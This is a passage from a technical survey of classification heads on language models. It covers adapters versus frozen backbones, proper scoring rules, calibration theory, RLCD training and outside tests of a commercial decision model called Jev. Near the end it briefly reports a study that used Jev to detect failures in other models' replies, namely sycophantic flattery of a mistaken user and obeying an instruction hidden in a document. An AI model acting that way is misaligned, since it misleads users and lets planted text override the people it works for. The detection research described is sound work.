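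*TrialJev* (2026), a model for judging whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, gave the same result on a larger scale. Across 6,975 pairs of patients and trials, the letter it wrote always matched the letter with the higher score, whether the backbone had 9 or 27 billion parameters. Reading the scores guarantees a valid answer and supplies a probability, but the matching letters show that it doesn't make the model better at the task. It also saves little time compared with limiting the model to writing one allowed token, which Zhou and colleagues found took only 3% to 4% longer than reading the scores, while ordinary generation took 32% to 44% longer.

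A new head can also fail on questions that the language-model head could at least attempt. Weng and colleagues built a judge at PayPal to sort records of coding sessions, using a query-key head and adapters on a 27-billion-parameter model. They trained the head from scratch on two yes/no questions, then asked it to choose among eight subject areas. It got 14% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A 4-billion-parameter judge started with the head from a released decision model and was then trained only on the same two yes/no questions. It got 52%, and the released model itself got 59%. A new head has to learn how to compare options, and it evidently can't learn this from two yes/no questions alone.

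Training the letter rows seems to add little for anyone who prefers the language model's own letter scores. Weng and colleagues found no detectable benefit from training these rows alongside adapters, though they tried only one random seed.

#### Released models against their backbones

Two other studies compared released decision models with the models they were built from. *XDecideBench* (2026) tested three decision models in twelve languages, and all three had better accuracy, Brier scores and calibration than their backbones in every language. Accuracy gains were larger for languages that are rarer on the web. For Perplexity's pplx-decider, the gain shrank by 1.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a language's share of web text.

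*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) compared Clef with Qwen3.8-27B, the backbone it started from, on medical images and reports. On a set of brain scans, their AUROCs differed by only 0.003, but Clef's top answer was right for 88.8% of scans and the backbone's for 61.5%. The backbone therefore ranked the scans about as well as Clef did, but its cut-off between answers was in the wrong place. A few labelled scans might have been enough to correct the cut-off.

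Clef's calibration on a set of chest X-rays was the best in the study, with an error of 0.025, but it answered yes to only 2.7% of the questions, though yes was correct for an average of 13%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, was 0.099 on a scale where 0 is guessing. The backbone answered yes to 65% of the questions but scored higher, at 0.322. The flat method in the ticket example had the same weakness as Clef.

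These comparisons can't isolate the head, because a released system also includes whatever training its developers gave it.

### A larger backbone

Changing the backbone made much more difference than changing the head. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* found that, with the cosine head, replacing Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.9% on familiar datasets and from 78.0% to 88.9% on new ones. About three-quarters of the gain on new datasets came from two of the five. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.8% on Belebele and from 56.1% to 72.5% on Kev, a mixed set that includes exam questions. The small model already sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics with 96.9% accuracy, and the larger model improved on that by only 1.6 points.

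Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters reached 89.8% and 90.8% on the new datasets after half as much training. Clef's much larger head scored within 0.2 points of the cosine head on familiar datasets at every size of Qwen3.

How the backbone was trained after pretraining hardly mattered. Four versions of Qwen3-4B were compared: one only pretrained, one that follows instructions, one that reasons before answering, and one that can switch reasoning on and off. All scored 85.9% on familiar datasets and between 88.9% and 89.4% on new ones. Versions trained further for search did no better on familiar datasets and up to 2.1 points worse on new ones. One of these was Qwen3-Embedding, which had already learned to compare texts by cosine, as the head does.

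Letting tokens use information from later in the prompt made the model worse. Decision 3.0 allows this in some layers so that the ticket's hidden states can reflect the question that follows it. In Qwen3-0.6B with a cosine head, the change lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.0 points on familiar datasets and by 5.4 to 11.8 points on new ones. Calibration error fell slightly on familiar datasets, to between 0.026 and 0.029, but rose on new ones, to between 0.074 and 0.110, so a calibration check on familiar data alone would have favored the worse model. The backbone had been trained with each token using only earlier tokens, and the adapters may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to change that.

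### What freezing costs

A frozen backbone can't benefit from adapters. Several studies measured how much adapters help by taking the same kind of token scores from a model before and after training the adapters. *TrialJev* did this for trial eligibility, *Decision Model Factory* (Ichikawa, 2026) for Japanese-language decisions with Google's Gemma 4 models, and *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) for bank queries and for JevBench, a public test of 231 decisions.

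| Task and source | Backbone | Unchanged | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial eligibility, AUROC (*TrialJev*) | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.559 | 0.867 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| Japanese decisions, score out of 100 (Ichikawa) | Gemma 4 E4B | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| Bank queries, accuracy (Li and Wagle) | Qwen3-0.6B | 22.2% | 59.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 69.0% | 75.4% |
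| JevBench, accuracy (Li and Wagle) | Qwen3-0.6B | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 81.4% | 84.0% |

In every pair, the smaller model gained more. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Qwen3.5 models. But the pairs aren't perfectly matched. The 9-billion-parameter model in *TrialJev* had only been pretrained, unlike the larger one, and Ichikawa's small model also learned from a larger teacher model.

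Calibration improved along with accuracy in Li and Wagle's smaller model, whose error on JevBench fell from 0.278 to 0.121. The larger model's error was already 0.057 and fell only to 0.050.

Fine-tuning can improve even a large model. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3.8-27B on three specialised language tasks and compared the adapted model with the original, which answered carefully optimised questions. Adapters raised the score from 45.3 to 68.9 on identifying the order of events in a text, and from 71.9 to 79.5 on detecting an author's stance. On implicit hate speech, the score rose from 60.4 to 63.5, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Each adapter took about one GPU-hour to train.

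These results overstate how much freezing hurts performance, because the unchanged models hadn't trained on labels. The adapters' gains combine the effect of the labels with the effect of changing the hidden states. A fairer comparison would be between the adapters and a head trained on the frozen backbone with the same labels. Chen and colleagues came closest to this when they trained only the letter rows, which barely helped. But those rows use a single hidden state at the end of the prompt, and a head with access to more of the prompt might do better.

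A frozen backbone that suits the task can be enough for a fixed set of classes. Zhou and colleagues also trained linear probes on DINOv2, a frozen model that processes only images, using 64 labelled pictures per class. The probes identified the correct breed in 95.7% of pet pictures, against 92.4% for the language model with adapters, and were also more accurate on everyday objects and satellite images. However, the probes can't add new classes from a written description.

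#### When the data change

Adapters learn from particular tasks, so their gains may not carry over to others. Zhou and colleagues trained one set of adapters on pets, everyday objects and satellite images, then tested the model on other tasks.

| Task | In training? | 2B, unchanged | 2B, with adapters | 4B, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Yes | 60.1% | 92.4% | 70.7% |
| Satellite images | Yes | 49.6% | 88.3% | 56.8% |
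| New photos of the same objects | Same classes | 93.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Textures | No | 45.9% | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| Science questions | No | 81.5% | 82.4% | 89.3% |

The adapters didn't reduce accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks, and they noticeably improved it on textures. But doubling the size of the backbone improved accuracy on textures more, without any training. On science questions, the adapters' gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Calibration on textures didn't improve along with accuracy, as the calibration error went from 0.19 to 0.20.

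Training on a narrow task can make a model less accurate on others. When Li and Wagle trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B only on recognising what customers want, its accuracy on bank queries rose by 7.7 points, but its accuracy on JevBench fell from 81.4% to 74.9% because it had started answering yes too often. Adding reasoning tasks and long documents to the training data reduced the loss to 1.3 points. With the same mixture, training adapters instead of all the weights gave 84.0% on JevBench, compared with 80.1%. The difference is nine questions out of 231, and Li and Wagle had used errors on this test to help choose their training data.

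*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* also shows how much familiarity with a benchmark can matter. It reports the full training of a 27-billion-parameter model, which ranked first of 11 on a public index of 37 benchmarks. The training data included the training portions of 13 of those benchmarks, and on the other 24 the model ranked fourth.

Fine-tuning the backbone can also damage the text it generates, a risk that freezing it avoids. When Li and Wagle let their fully fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model generate text, it added stray text after its answer to 69 of the 231 JevBench questions. Penalizing changes to its other token probabilities, relative to the original model, eliminated the problem. Adapters also needed this penalty.

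The largest improvement on JevBench came without any training, when Li and Wagle let the unchanged 4-billion-parameter model reason in text before they read its option scores. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 94.8%. Up to 256 tokens of reasoning made no significant difference, because the model used them to restate the task. The method loses much of the speed that makes decision heads attractive, but it improved accuracy on hard questions far more than any of the fine-tuning did.

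## Training a head to give truthful probabilities

A new head's probabilities are meaningless until training adjusts its weights. For each training question, the software compares the head's probabilities with the answer, computes a penalty called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The meaning of the resulting probabilities depends on the loss formula and the source of the answers.

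### Penalties that favour the true probability

Suppose 70% of the tickets resembling the one about the double charge belong to billing, and nothing in their hidden states distinguishes them from the other 30%. The best probability for billing is then 0.7. A scoring rule computes a penalty from a predicted probability $p$ and the outcome. The rule is proper if $p = q$ minimizes the expected penalty for an event with true probability $q$, and strictly proper if only $p = q$ does.

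For a single event, the Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p = q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log loss, also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The slope of its expected value is

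$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)\Big] = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

This is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the minimum is again at $p = q$. Both results also hold for more than two options. The Brier score then adds the squared errors for all options, and the log loss uses only the probability assigned to the correct one.

A reward of $p$ when the event happens and $1-p$ when it doesn't may look just as sensible, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the true chance is exactly one half. For a true chance of 0.7:

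| Probability given to billing | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning often gives a language model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to it, its expected reward is the linear one in the last column. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that this kind of training improved models' performance on decision tasks but made them extremely overconfident.

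The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score for evaluating weather forecasts in 1950. The statistician Leonard Savage linked proper scoring rules to convex functions in 1971. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). Every convex function of the probabilities defines a proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

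Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, explain proper scoring rules through the cost of decisions. Suppose a company has a person check every ticket whose probability of being urgent is above a threshold $c$. An unnecessary check costs $c$ and a missed urgent ticket costs $1-c$, which makes $c$ the best threshold. The cost of these decisions is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one, because 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.5. Averaging the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the Brier score:

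$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 \;\text{ if urgent}, \qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 \;\text{ if not}$$

The log loss is the same integral with each threshold $c$ weighted by $1/(c(1-c))$. It gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

### Confident mistakes

The two rules differ most when a head is confident and wrong. If the head gave the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the Brier score for that event is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.3. If it gave a probability of one in a million, the Brier score rises only to almost 1.0, its maximum, while the log loss rises to 13.8. A single mislabeled ticket can add as much log loss as about 20 tickets given a probability of 0.5.

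During training, the log loss also makes much larger corrections to confident mistakes. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and let $z$ be the score that the head converts to $p$. The slopes with respect to $z$, which set the size of each correction, are

$$\text{log loss: } p-y \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score: } 2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$$

If the event happened but the head gave it a probability of 0.001, the slope's size is 0.999 for the log loss and 0.002 for the Brier score. Roitman argues that smaller corrections to confident predictions steer a head towards moderate probabilities. But because these corrections are so small, training on the Brier score alone barely corrects the worst mistakes.

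Several developers combine the log loss and the Brier score, and the sum of two strictly proper rules is also strictly proper. Antunes and colleagues add them so that the log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes and the bounded Brier term limits the influence of wrong labels, although the sum is still unbounded. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small decision model, also uses a mixture, and *LightDecision-1* gives equal weights to the log loss and half the Brier score.

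The choice of scoring rule also affects evaluation. In *Beyond Ranking* (2026), a test of relevance judgments for search results, recalibration lowered Jev's mean log loss from 1.044 to 0.654 but lowered the Brier score on only some document collections. One likely reason is that recalibration mostly made very confident errors less confident, and such errors affect the log loss far more than the Brier score.

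### Ordered options

The Brier score and the log loss ignore the order of the options. Suppose a ticket's urgency can be low, medium, high or critical, and the correct label is critical. One head gives 0.6 to critical and 0.4 to high, and another gives 0.6 to critical and 0.4 to low. Both have a Brier score of 0.32 and a log loss of 0.51, although the first head put its remaining probability much closer to the correct label.

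The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, compares cumulative probabilities instead:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(P_k - Y_k)^2$$

Here $P_k$ is the total probability of the lowest $k$ levels, and $Y_k$ is 1 if the true level is among them and 0 otherwise. The first head scores 0.4² = 0.16. The second scores 3 × 0.4² = 0.48, because its misplaced probability counts at all three boundaries. The ranked probability score is proper. Antunes and colleagues add it to the log loss for ordered questions but leave open whether this helps.

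Other ways of using the order of the ratings can bias the probabilities. Ichikawa adds a penalty for the absolute difference between the head's average rating and the true rating. When each training question has a single label, this penalty makes the loss improper, because the median, not the mean, minimises expected absolute error. For example, if a ticket has a 0.7 chance of being rated 1 and a 0.3 chance of being rated 2, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the combined loss is lowest when the head gives a rating of 2 a probability of 0.23 rather than 0.3.

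### Why a low calibration error proves little

The decomposition of the Brier score follows from the same algebra as the proof above. Group the answers by the probability they received. Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with probability $p_k$, a fraction $o_k$ of them were right, and the overall fraction is $\bar o$. Within a group, the average squared error is $(p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over all $N$ answers and rearranging gives

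$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The three terms are the penalty for miscalibration, the credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and the constant from the ten-ticket example. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the gaps between $p_k$ and $o_k$, so it does not measure resolution.

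Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, predicted whether credit card complaints to a US regulator would end with the company paying the customer, which happened in 16.9% of 10,000 test complaints. They also ran a calibration check that goes back to Alan Turing. It averages the odds that each forecast gave against the actual outcome, and the average is 1 for calibrated forecasts.

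| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC | Turing's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous year's rate for every complaint | 0.141 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B, letter scores | 0.364 | 0.73 | 219 |
| Qwen3-30B, recalibrated | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Small model trained on outcomes | 0.119 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The constant forecast of 0.171 has an ECE of about 0.002 and passes Turing's check, but it has no resolution because it gives every complaint the same probability. Its Brier score is almost exactly the uncertainty term, 0.169 × 0.831 = 0.140. The best model fails the check because the 1% of complaints with the most confident errors make up two-thirds of its total. Qwen3-30B was far worse than the constant forecast before recalibration and only slightly better afterward. Recalibration removed at least 0.227 of calibration penalty but couldn't improve the ranking.

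A method can also lower its ECE by reducing its resolution. In results Tian and colleagues published in 2023, new calibration methods had a better ECE than the baseline on a trivia test but a worse Brier score. Estienne and colleagues cite these results and recommend choosing the method with the better Brier score.

### What a proper loss doesn't guarantee

A proper loss is lowest at the true probability if the head can output any probability for any input, but a real head has limited flexibility and finite training data.

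Some agreement with the data is automatic. For a linear probe trained with the log loss, the slope with respect to the constant $b$ (the bias) is the sum of $p_i - y_i$ over the training examples. At the minimum this sum is zero, so the average probability equals the share of examples where the event happened. The corresponding condition for each weight is

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,h_{ij} = 0$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the $j$th number in example $i$'s hidden state. The average is therefore also right for any group of training examples that a weighted sum of those numbers marks with 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For other groups, errors can cancel. A probe that gives 0.7 to every ticket matches an overall rate of 70% even if it is right for 90% of English tickets and 50% of Portuguese ones.

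*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, is badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Half the cases are positive, with a single input $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3, and half are negative, with $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1. The true chance of a positive is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1, but the model can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss reaches about 0.81 just below $x = 1$. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss because it also gives 0.5 to cases outside that range, where the outcome is certain.

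Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities reduces a strictly proper loss. They also prove that if no sufficiently smooth adjustment of the probabilities lowers the Brier score by more than 0.01, a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.1.

They suggest that this explains why large neural networks are often well calibrated. Their reason is that a deep network can learn such an adjustment in its own layers, which a linear probe can't do. This is a reason to expect better calibration from a head with extra layers, or from a model with trained adapters, but only if there are enough data. The amount of data matters because the result concerns the loss on the whole population of cases, and a flexible model can minimise the loss on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

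Estienne and colleagues found this kind of overfitting when they trained adapters on small labelled sets. The models' decisions improved greatly, but their probabilities were worse than they could have been. Recalibrating on the same examples made no difference, presumably because the adapters had already minimised the loss on them. Holding some examples back for recalibration left fewer for training the adapters, so the researchers developed a three-stage procedure that combines the two kinds of training.

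Probabilities are even harder to calibrate on new tasks. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained adapters on two small Qwen3 models that use letter scores. The adapted models had an ECE of 0.013 to 0.015 on familiar tasks and up to 0.22 on unfamiliar sets of options.

### What the training labels measure

Minimising a proper loss trains a head to predict the distribution of its training labels. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish the chance that an event happens, the chance that an annotator picks an answer, and the probability that another model assigns to that answer. A head can estimate one of these well and the others badly.

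#### Real outcomes

Outcomes are the most direct target when the user wants to predict an event, such as whether code will pass its tests. But recorded outcomes can be wrong. For example, if a company counts every reopened ticket as a routing error, it will include some tickets that customers reopened only to ask a new question. If a fraction $f$ of outcome labels is flipped at random, a head learns $f + (1-2f)q$ instead of the true chance $q$. With 10% flipped, a routing that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time. Yuan found that a standard correction recovered most of the lost calibration when the error rate was known.

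#### Annotators' answers

A question such as "Is this customer angry?" may have no later outcome to check the answer against. If seven of ten annotators say yes, LightDecision-1's training target would be 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no. A head can also learn these proportions from one annotator's answer per ticket, given enough similar tickets. Majority votes discard the proportions by recording a 7–3 split as yes, which trains the head to give yes a probability near 1.

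The same problem affects testing. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured calibration against one agreed label per text, but noted that trained annotators disagree about many of the concepts. A head that accurately predicted a 7–3 split among annotators would look underconfident on such a test.

#### A larger model's probabilities

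Probabilities from a larger model, the teacher, are cheap, and Ichikawa mixes them with true labels. But a head that learns only from a teacher learns its errors too. For a linear model with $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples, Sudjianto and Burakov compare the expected error from the two kinds of training:

$$\text{outcomes: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \qquad\qquad \text{teacher: } B + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

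Here $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in the outcomes, $\tau^2$ is the noise in the teacher's numbers, and $B$ is the teacher's systematic error. More data shrinks the fractions but not $B$. If the teacher is less noisy than the outcomes, it's the better source to train on until the dataset is large enough for $B$ to outweigh that advantage. In their simulation with five inputs, outcomes became the better source at about 19 examples. FunDM's heads were more accurate when they copied the full model than when they trained on correct answers, so they may have had too few examples to reach their own crossover point.

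Measuring agreement with the teacher can't reveal $B$, since a perfect copy agrees completely and has all of the teacher's errors.

The complaints experiment compared these targets on real data. The teacher was a logistic regression trained on the words of complaints from 2015 to 2018. Sudjianto and Burakov trained two copies of a student, Qwen2.5-0.5B with adapters and a small head, on 64,000 later complaints. One copy learned from the companies' actual decisions and the other from the teacher's probabilities. They also trained simple classifiers on the outcomes of the same 64,000 complaints, using either the frozen model's hidden states or older word vectors. The cost column gives an unnecessary escalation a weight of 0.2 and a missed payment a weight of 0.8.

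| Input to the classifier | Training target | Brier score | Cost per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (the teacher) | Older outcomes | 0.124 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B with adapters | Teacher's probabilities | 0.121 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B with adapters | Outcomes | 0.119 | 82.7 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B | Outcomes | 0.121 | 85.4 |
| Word vectors | Outcomes | 0.123 | 90.7 |

The student trained on the teacher's labels had about the same cost as the teacher, while the student trained on outcomes had an 8% lower cost. Even the frozen model trained on outcomes had a lower cost than the adapted model trained on the teacher's labels.

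The last two rows also separate the effect of access to a language model from the effect of training on labels. Both classifiers were trained on the same outcomes and had the same kind of head, so the saving of 5.3 per 1,000 must come from the frozen model's hidden states. Training on labels mattered at least as much. The recalibrated Qwen3-30B, a much larger model that used outcomes only for recalibration, cost 100.7. These differences come from one training run per student and one kind of decision. The teacher's data were also several years older, which may account for some of its errors.

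### Reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions

TypeSafe says it trained Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", or RLCD, but hasn't published the reward, the data or the architecture. Four days after Jev's release, the developer Anthony Maio released eve-rlcd, an open replication based on Qwen3-0.6B. Ibrahim and Zaki describe its reward as the outcome minus the probability of the chosen option.

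In training, the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. If it gives billing a probability of 0.67 and picks it, the reward is 0.33 when billing is right and −0.67 when it's wrong. A method called REINFORCE then makes the chosen option more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. If billing is right 67% of the time, the average reward for choosing it is 0.67 × 0.33 − 0.33 × 0.67 = 0, so on average the updates don't change its probability.

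The general result takes two steps. Let $p_a$ be the probability of option $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the slope with respect to the model's weights. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by $\nabla \ln p_a$ and treats the reward as a fixed number. The expected update is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla \ln p_a = \sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2$$

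The first step uses $\nabla \ln p_a = \nabla p_a / p_a$, and the second is the chain rule. On average, the training therefore performs gradient descent on half the Brier score. According to Antunes and colleagues, Maio also describes REINFORCE with this reward as giving an unbiased estimate of half the Brier score's gradient.

Training has to treat the reward as fixed, because the reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If there are two options and one has a true chance of 0.7, the expected reward is highest when the head gives that option a probability of 0.6. Training software that also differentiated the reward would push the head towards 0.6.

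The Brier score fails as a fixed reward. Yuan examined a reward of one minus the squared error of the chosen option's probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.67 for billing, 0.22 for technical support and 0.10 for sales, and billing is right. Choosing billing earns 1 − 0.33² = 0.89, technical support earns 0.95, and sales earns 0.99. Sales earns the most because its probability is closest to zero, the correct value for a wrong answer. In one training run, this reward cut accuracy on ordered questions from 63.6% to 11.1%. Using the same score directly as a loss avoided this drop.

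Other developers use the name RLCD for different procedures. The training of Laya, an open decision model, adds random noise to the options' scores and rewards the resulting probabilities with a combination of proper scoring rules. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) proves that this method improves a smoothed version of the combined rule on average. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a similar method that limits the logarithmic penalty, but doesn't claim that the resulting reward is always strictly proper. It doesn't compare the larger models with versions trained without RLCD, so RLCD's benefit for those models is unknown.

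When the correct answers are available, reinforcement learning seems to add little. Antunes and colleagues use the scoring rules directly because this has the same optimum without the noise from random choices. Yuan tested four methods based on the outcomes of chosen options, and none had a lower average ECE on unfamiliar sets of options than ordinary cross-entropy with a fitted temperature. *SanSi* (2026) used the same reward as eve-rlcd and found no measurable loss of accuracy and no advantage compared with direct training.

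Ibrahim and Zaki compared Maio's model with the untrained Qwen3-0.6B, reading letter scores from both. Training raised the F1 score (out of 100) from 28.1 to 49.7 for recognising emotions and lowered it from 43.7 to 38.8 for judging which speaker has more power. The comparison measures the effect of the training as a whole, and training with an ordinary loss might have had a similar effect.

Learning from chosen options is more useful once a system is in service. A company that sends a ticket to technical support learns whether that was right, but not which other team would have been right. Many developers fine-tune only on the successes. Yuan instead applied the Brier score to the chosen option's probability, so that training also uses the failures. With 5,000 simulated records of bank queries, this method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than training on the successes alone, and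 its ECE was 0.053 lower. It was 1.5 points less accurate than training with the correct answer to every query.

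## Jev and independent tests of its probabilities

TypeSafe's Jev prompted most of the recent work on typed decision models, and 22 of the 28 papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed tested it directly. Customers reach Jev only through TypeSafe's servers, so outsiders can't examine its hidden states or training data. They can still compare its probabilities with known answers, and several groups did so within weeks of its release.

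### Text in, probabilities out

A request to Jev contains a text or a structured record and one or more questions, each of which is one of three types. A Choice question lists up to 255 options, and Jev returns a probability for each. A Score question describes 2 to 10 ordered levels, and Jev returns a probability for each level and the probability-weighted average of the levels. For a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a Noul, Jev returns only the probability of yes. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Noul is short for Bernoulli, after the distribution for events with two outcomes.

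Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a real request about a support ticket. The customer's payouts had bounced three times in a week, and two contractors had to be paid by Friday.

| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four teams should handle this? | Choice | Billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Yes/no | Yes, 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score, levels 0 to 3 | Level 2 ("Frustrated"), 0.66; average level 2.34 |
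| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Yes/no | Yes, 0.07 |

All four answers arrived together after 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast chatbot model from Google, took 1.38 seconds to write its answers to the same questions.

TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) paid $9.15 for 346,009 requests. Responses took 360 milliseconds on average, within the 70 to 500 milliseconds that TypeSafe advertises.

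Jev outputs probabilities without explanations. When Willison used it to rate each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", wealthy Cupertino came first and East Palo Alto last. Users can't ask it what that ranking was based on, so they have to judge Jev by its results on examples with known answers.

### What TypeSafe says and what outsiders inferred

TypeSafe's founder announced the model in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). The announcement credits a new architecture, a sampler that produces all answers in parallel, and the training method RLCD. It also says that Jev can't hallucinate. This is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside the list of options, but it can still pick the wrong one.

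Almeida promises calibrated probabilities with every answer, but explains "calibrated" as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy, which describes discrimination rather than calibration. The inflated method in the ten-ticket example met this standard perfectly, even though all the answers it gave with 0.85 confidence were wrong.

TypeSafe also evaluates Jev against an unusual standard. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that the company's announcement treats the predictions of the largest outside models as "reference probabilities". Tang and Zheng note that TypeSafe compares Jev's answers with the average answer of two leading language models and publishes no results on public benchmarks. Such a comparison can't reveal errors that Jev shares with the larger models.

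Most of what outsiders believe about Jev's design comes from experiments by the independent researcher Archer Hume, summarised in *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026). Hume found that Jev took about as long to answer a question with 2 options as one with 200. A model that wrote out a probability for each option would have taken longer with 200, so Jev probably scores all the options at once. But the timing fits several of the readouts described earlier, including plain letter scores.

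Hume also put a piece of information into one question and found that it didn't affect the answer to another question about the same text. This is probably because Jev processes the text once and then handles each question in a separate branch, much as LightDecision-1 does with options.

AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar also cite a TechCrunch report that Jev is a transformer trained on synthetic data, and that some observers suspect it is built on an existing open model. An open project called Kev followed Hume's description to build decision models on Qwen3.5 backbones, and came close to Jev's reported accuracy on its own test set. This result shows that the design works, but doesn't establish that Jev uses it.

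TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture, size, weights, training data or reward. It says only that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". There is no public evidence that Jev has a frozen backbone, or even a separate backbone and head. Tests of Jev therefore measure a complete trained system, and can't show what a small head on an unchanged language model would achieve.

### Tests against known answers

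#### Crash reports

The most careful test used police officers' written accounts of road crashes in Texas. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, asked Jev 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, 16 of them yes/no questions such as whether alcohol was involved. Three trained coders then labelled what officers had written in 400 of the accounts, without seeing Jev's probabilities. Most of the factors are rare, and a random sample would have contained almost no examples of some, so Rafe and Das chose accounts to cover the whole range of Jev's probabilities. They then weighted the 2,416 usable judgments to match the full collection.

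Jev separated the cases well, and its Brier score was 83% lower than that of a constant forecast. But its average probability of yes was 4.8%, while the true share of yes answers was 2.7%. A company that added up Jev's probabilities to estimate how often these factors occur would overcount by about 80%.

Rafe and Das also measured how the true chance of yes changes as Jev's probability $p$ rises, using the log-odds of each:

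$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $q$ is the true chance, and a calibrated model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Jev's intercept $a$ was −0.82, so its probabilities were too high overall. Its slope $b$ was 1.63, so they were also too close to one half on both sides.

#### Misbehaving language models

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect failures in other models' replies, such as flattering a mistaken user or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. They assembled 7,193 examples from 44 benchmarks and could check calibration on 31 of those benchmarks with one standard yes/no question.

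Jev's ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median ECE for individual benchmarks was 0.168. Pooling can hide errors because they cancel out, as they did for the probe that gave 0.7 to both English and Portuguese tickets.

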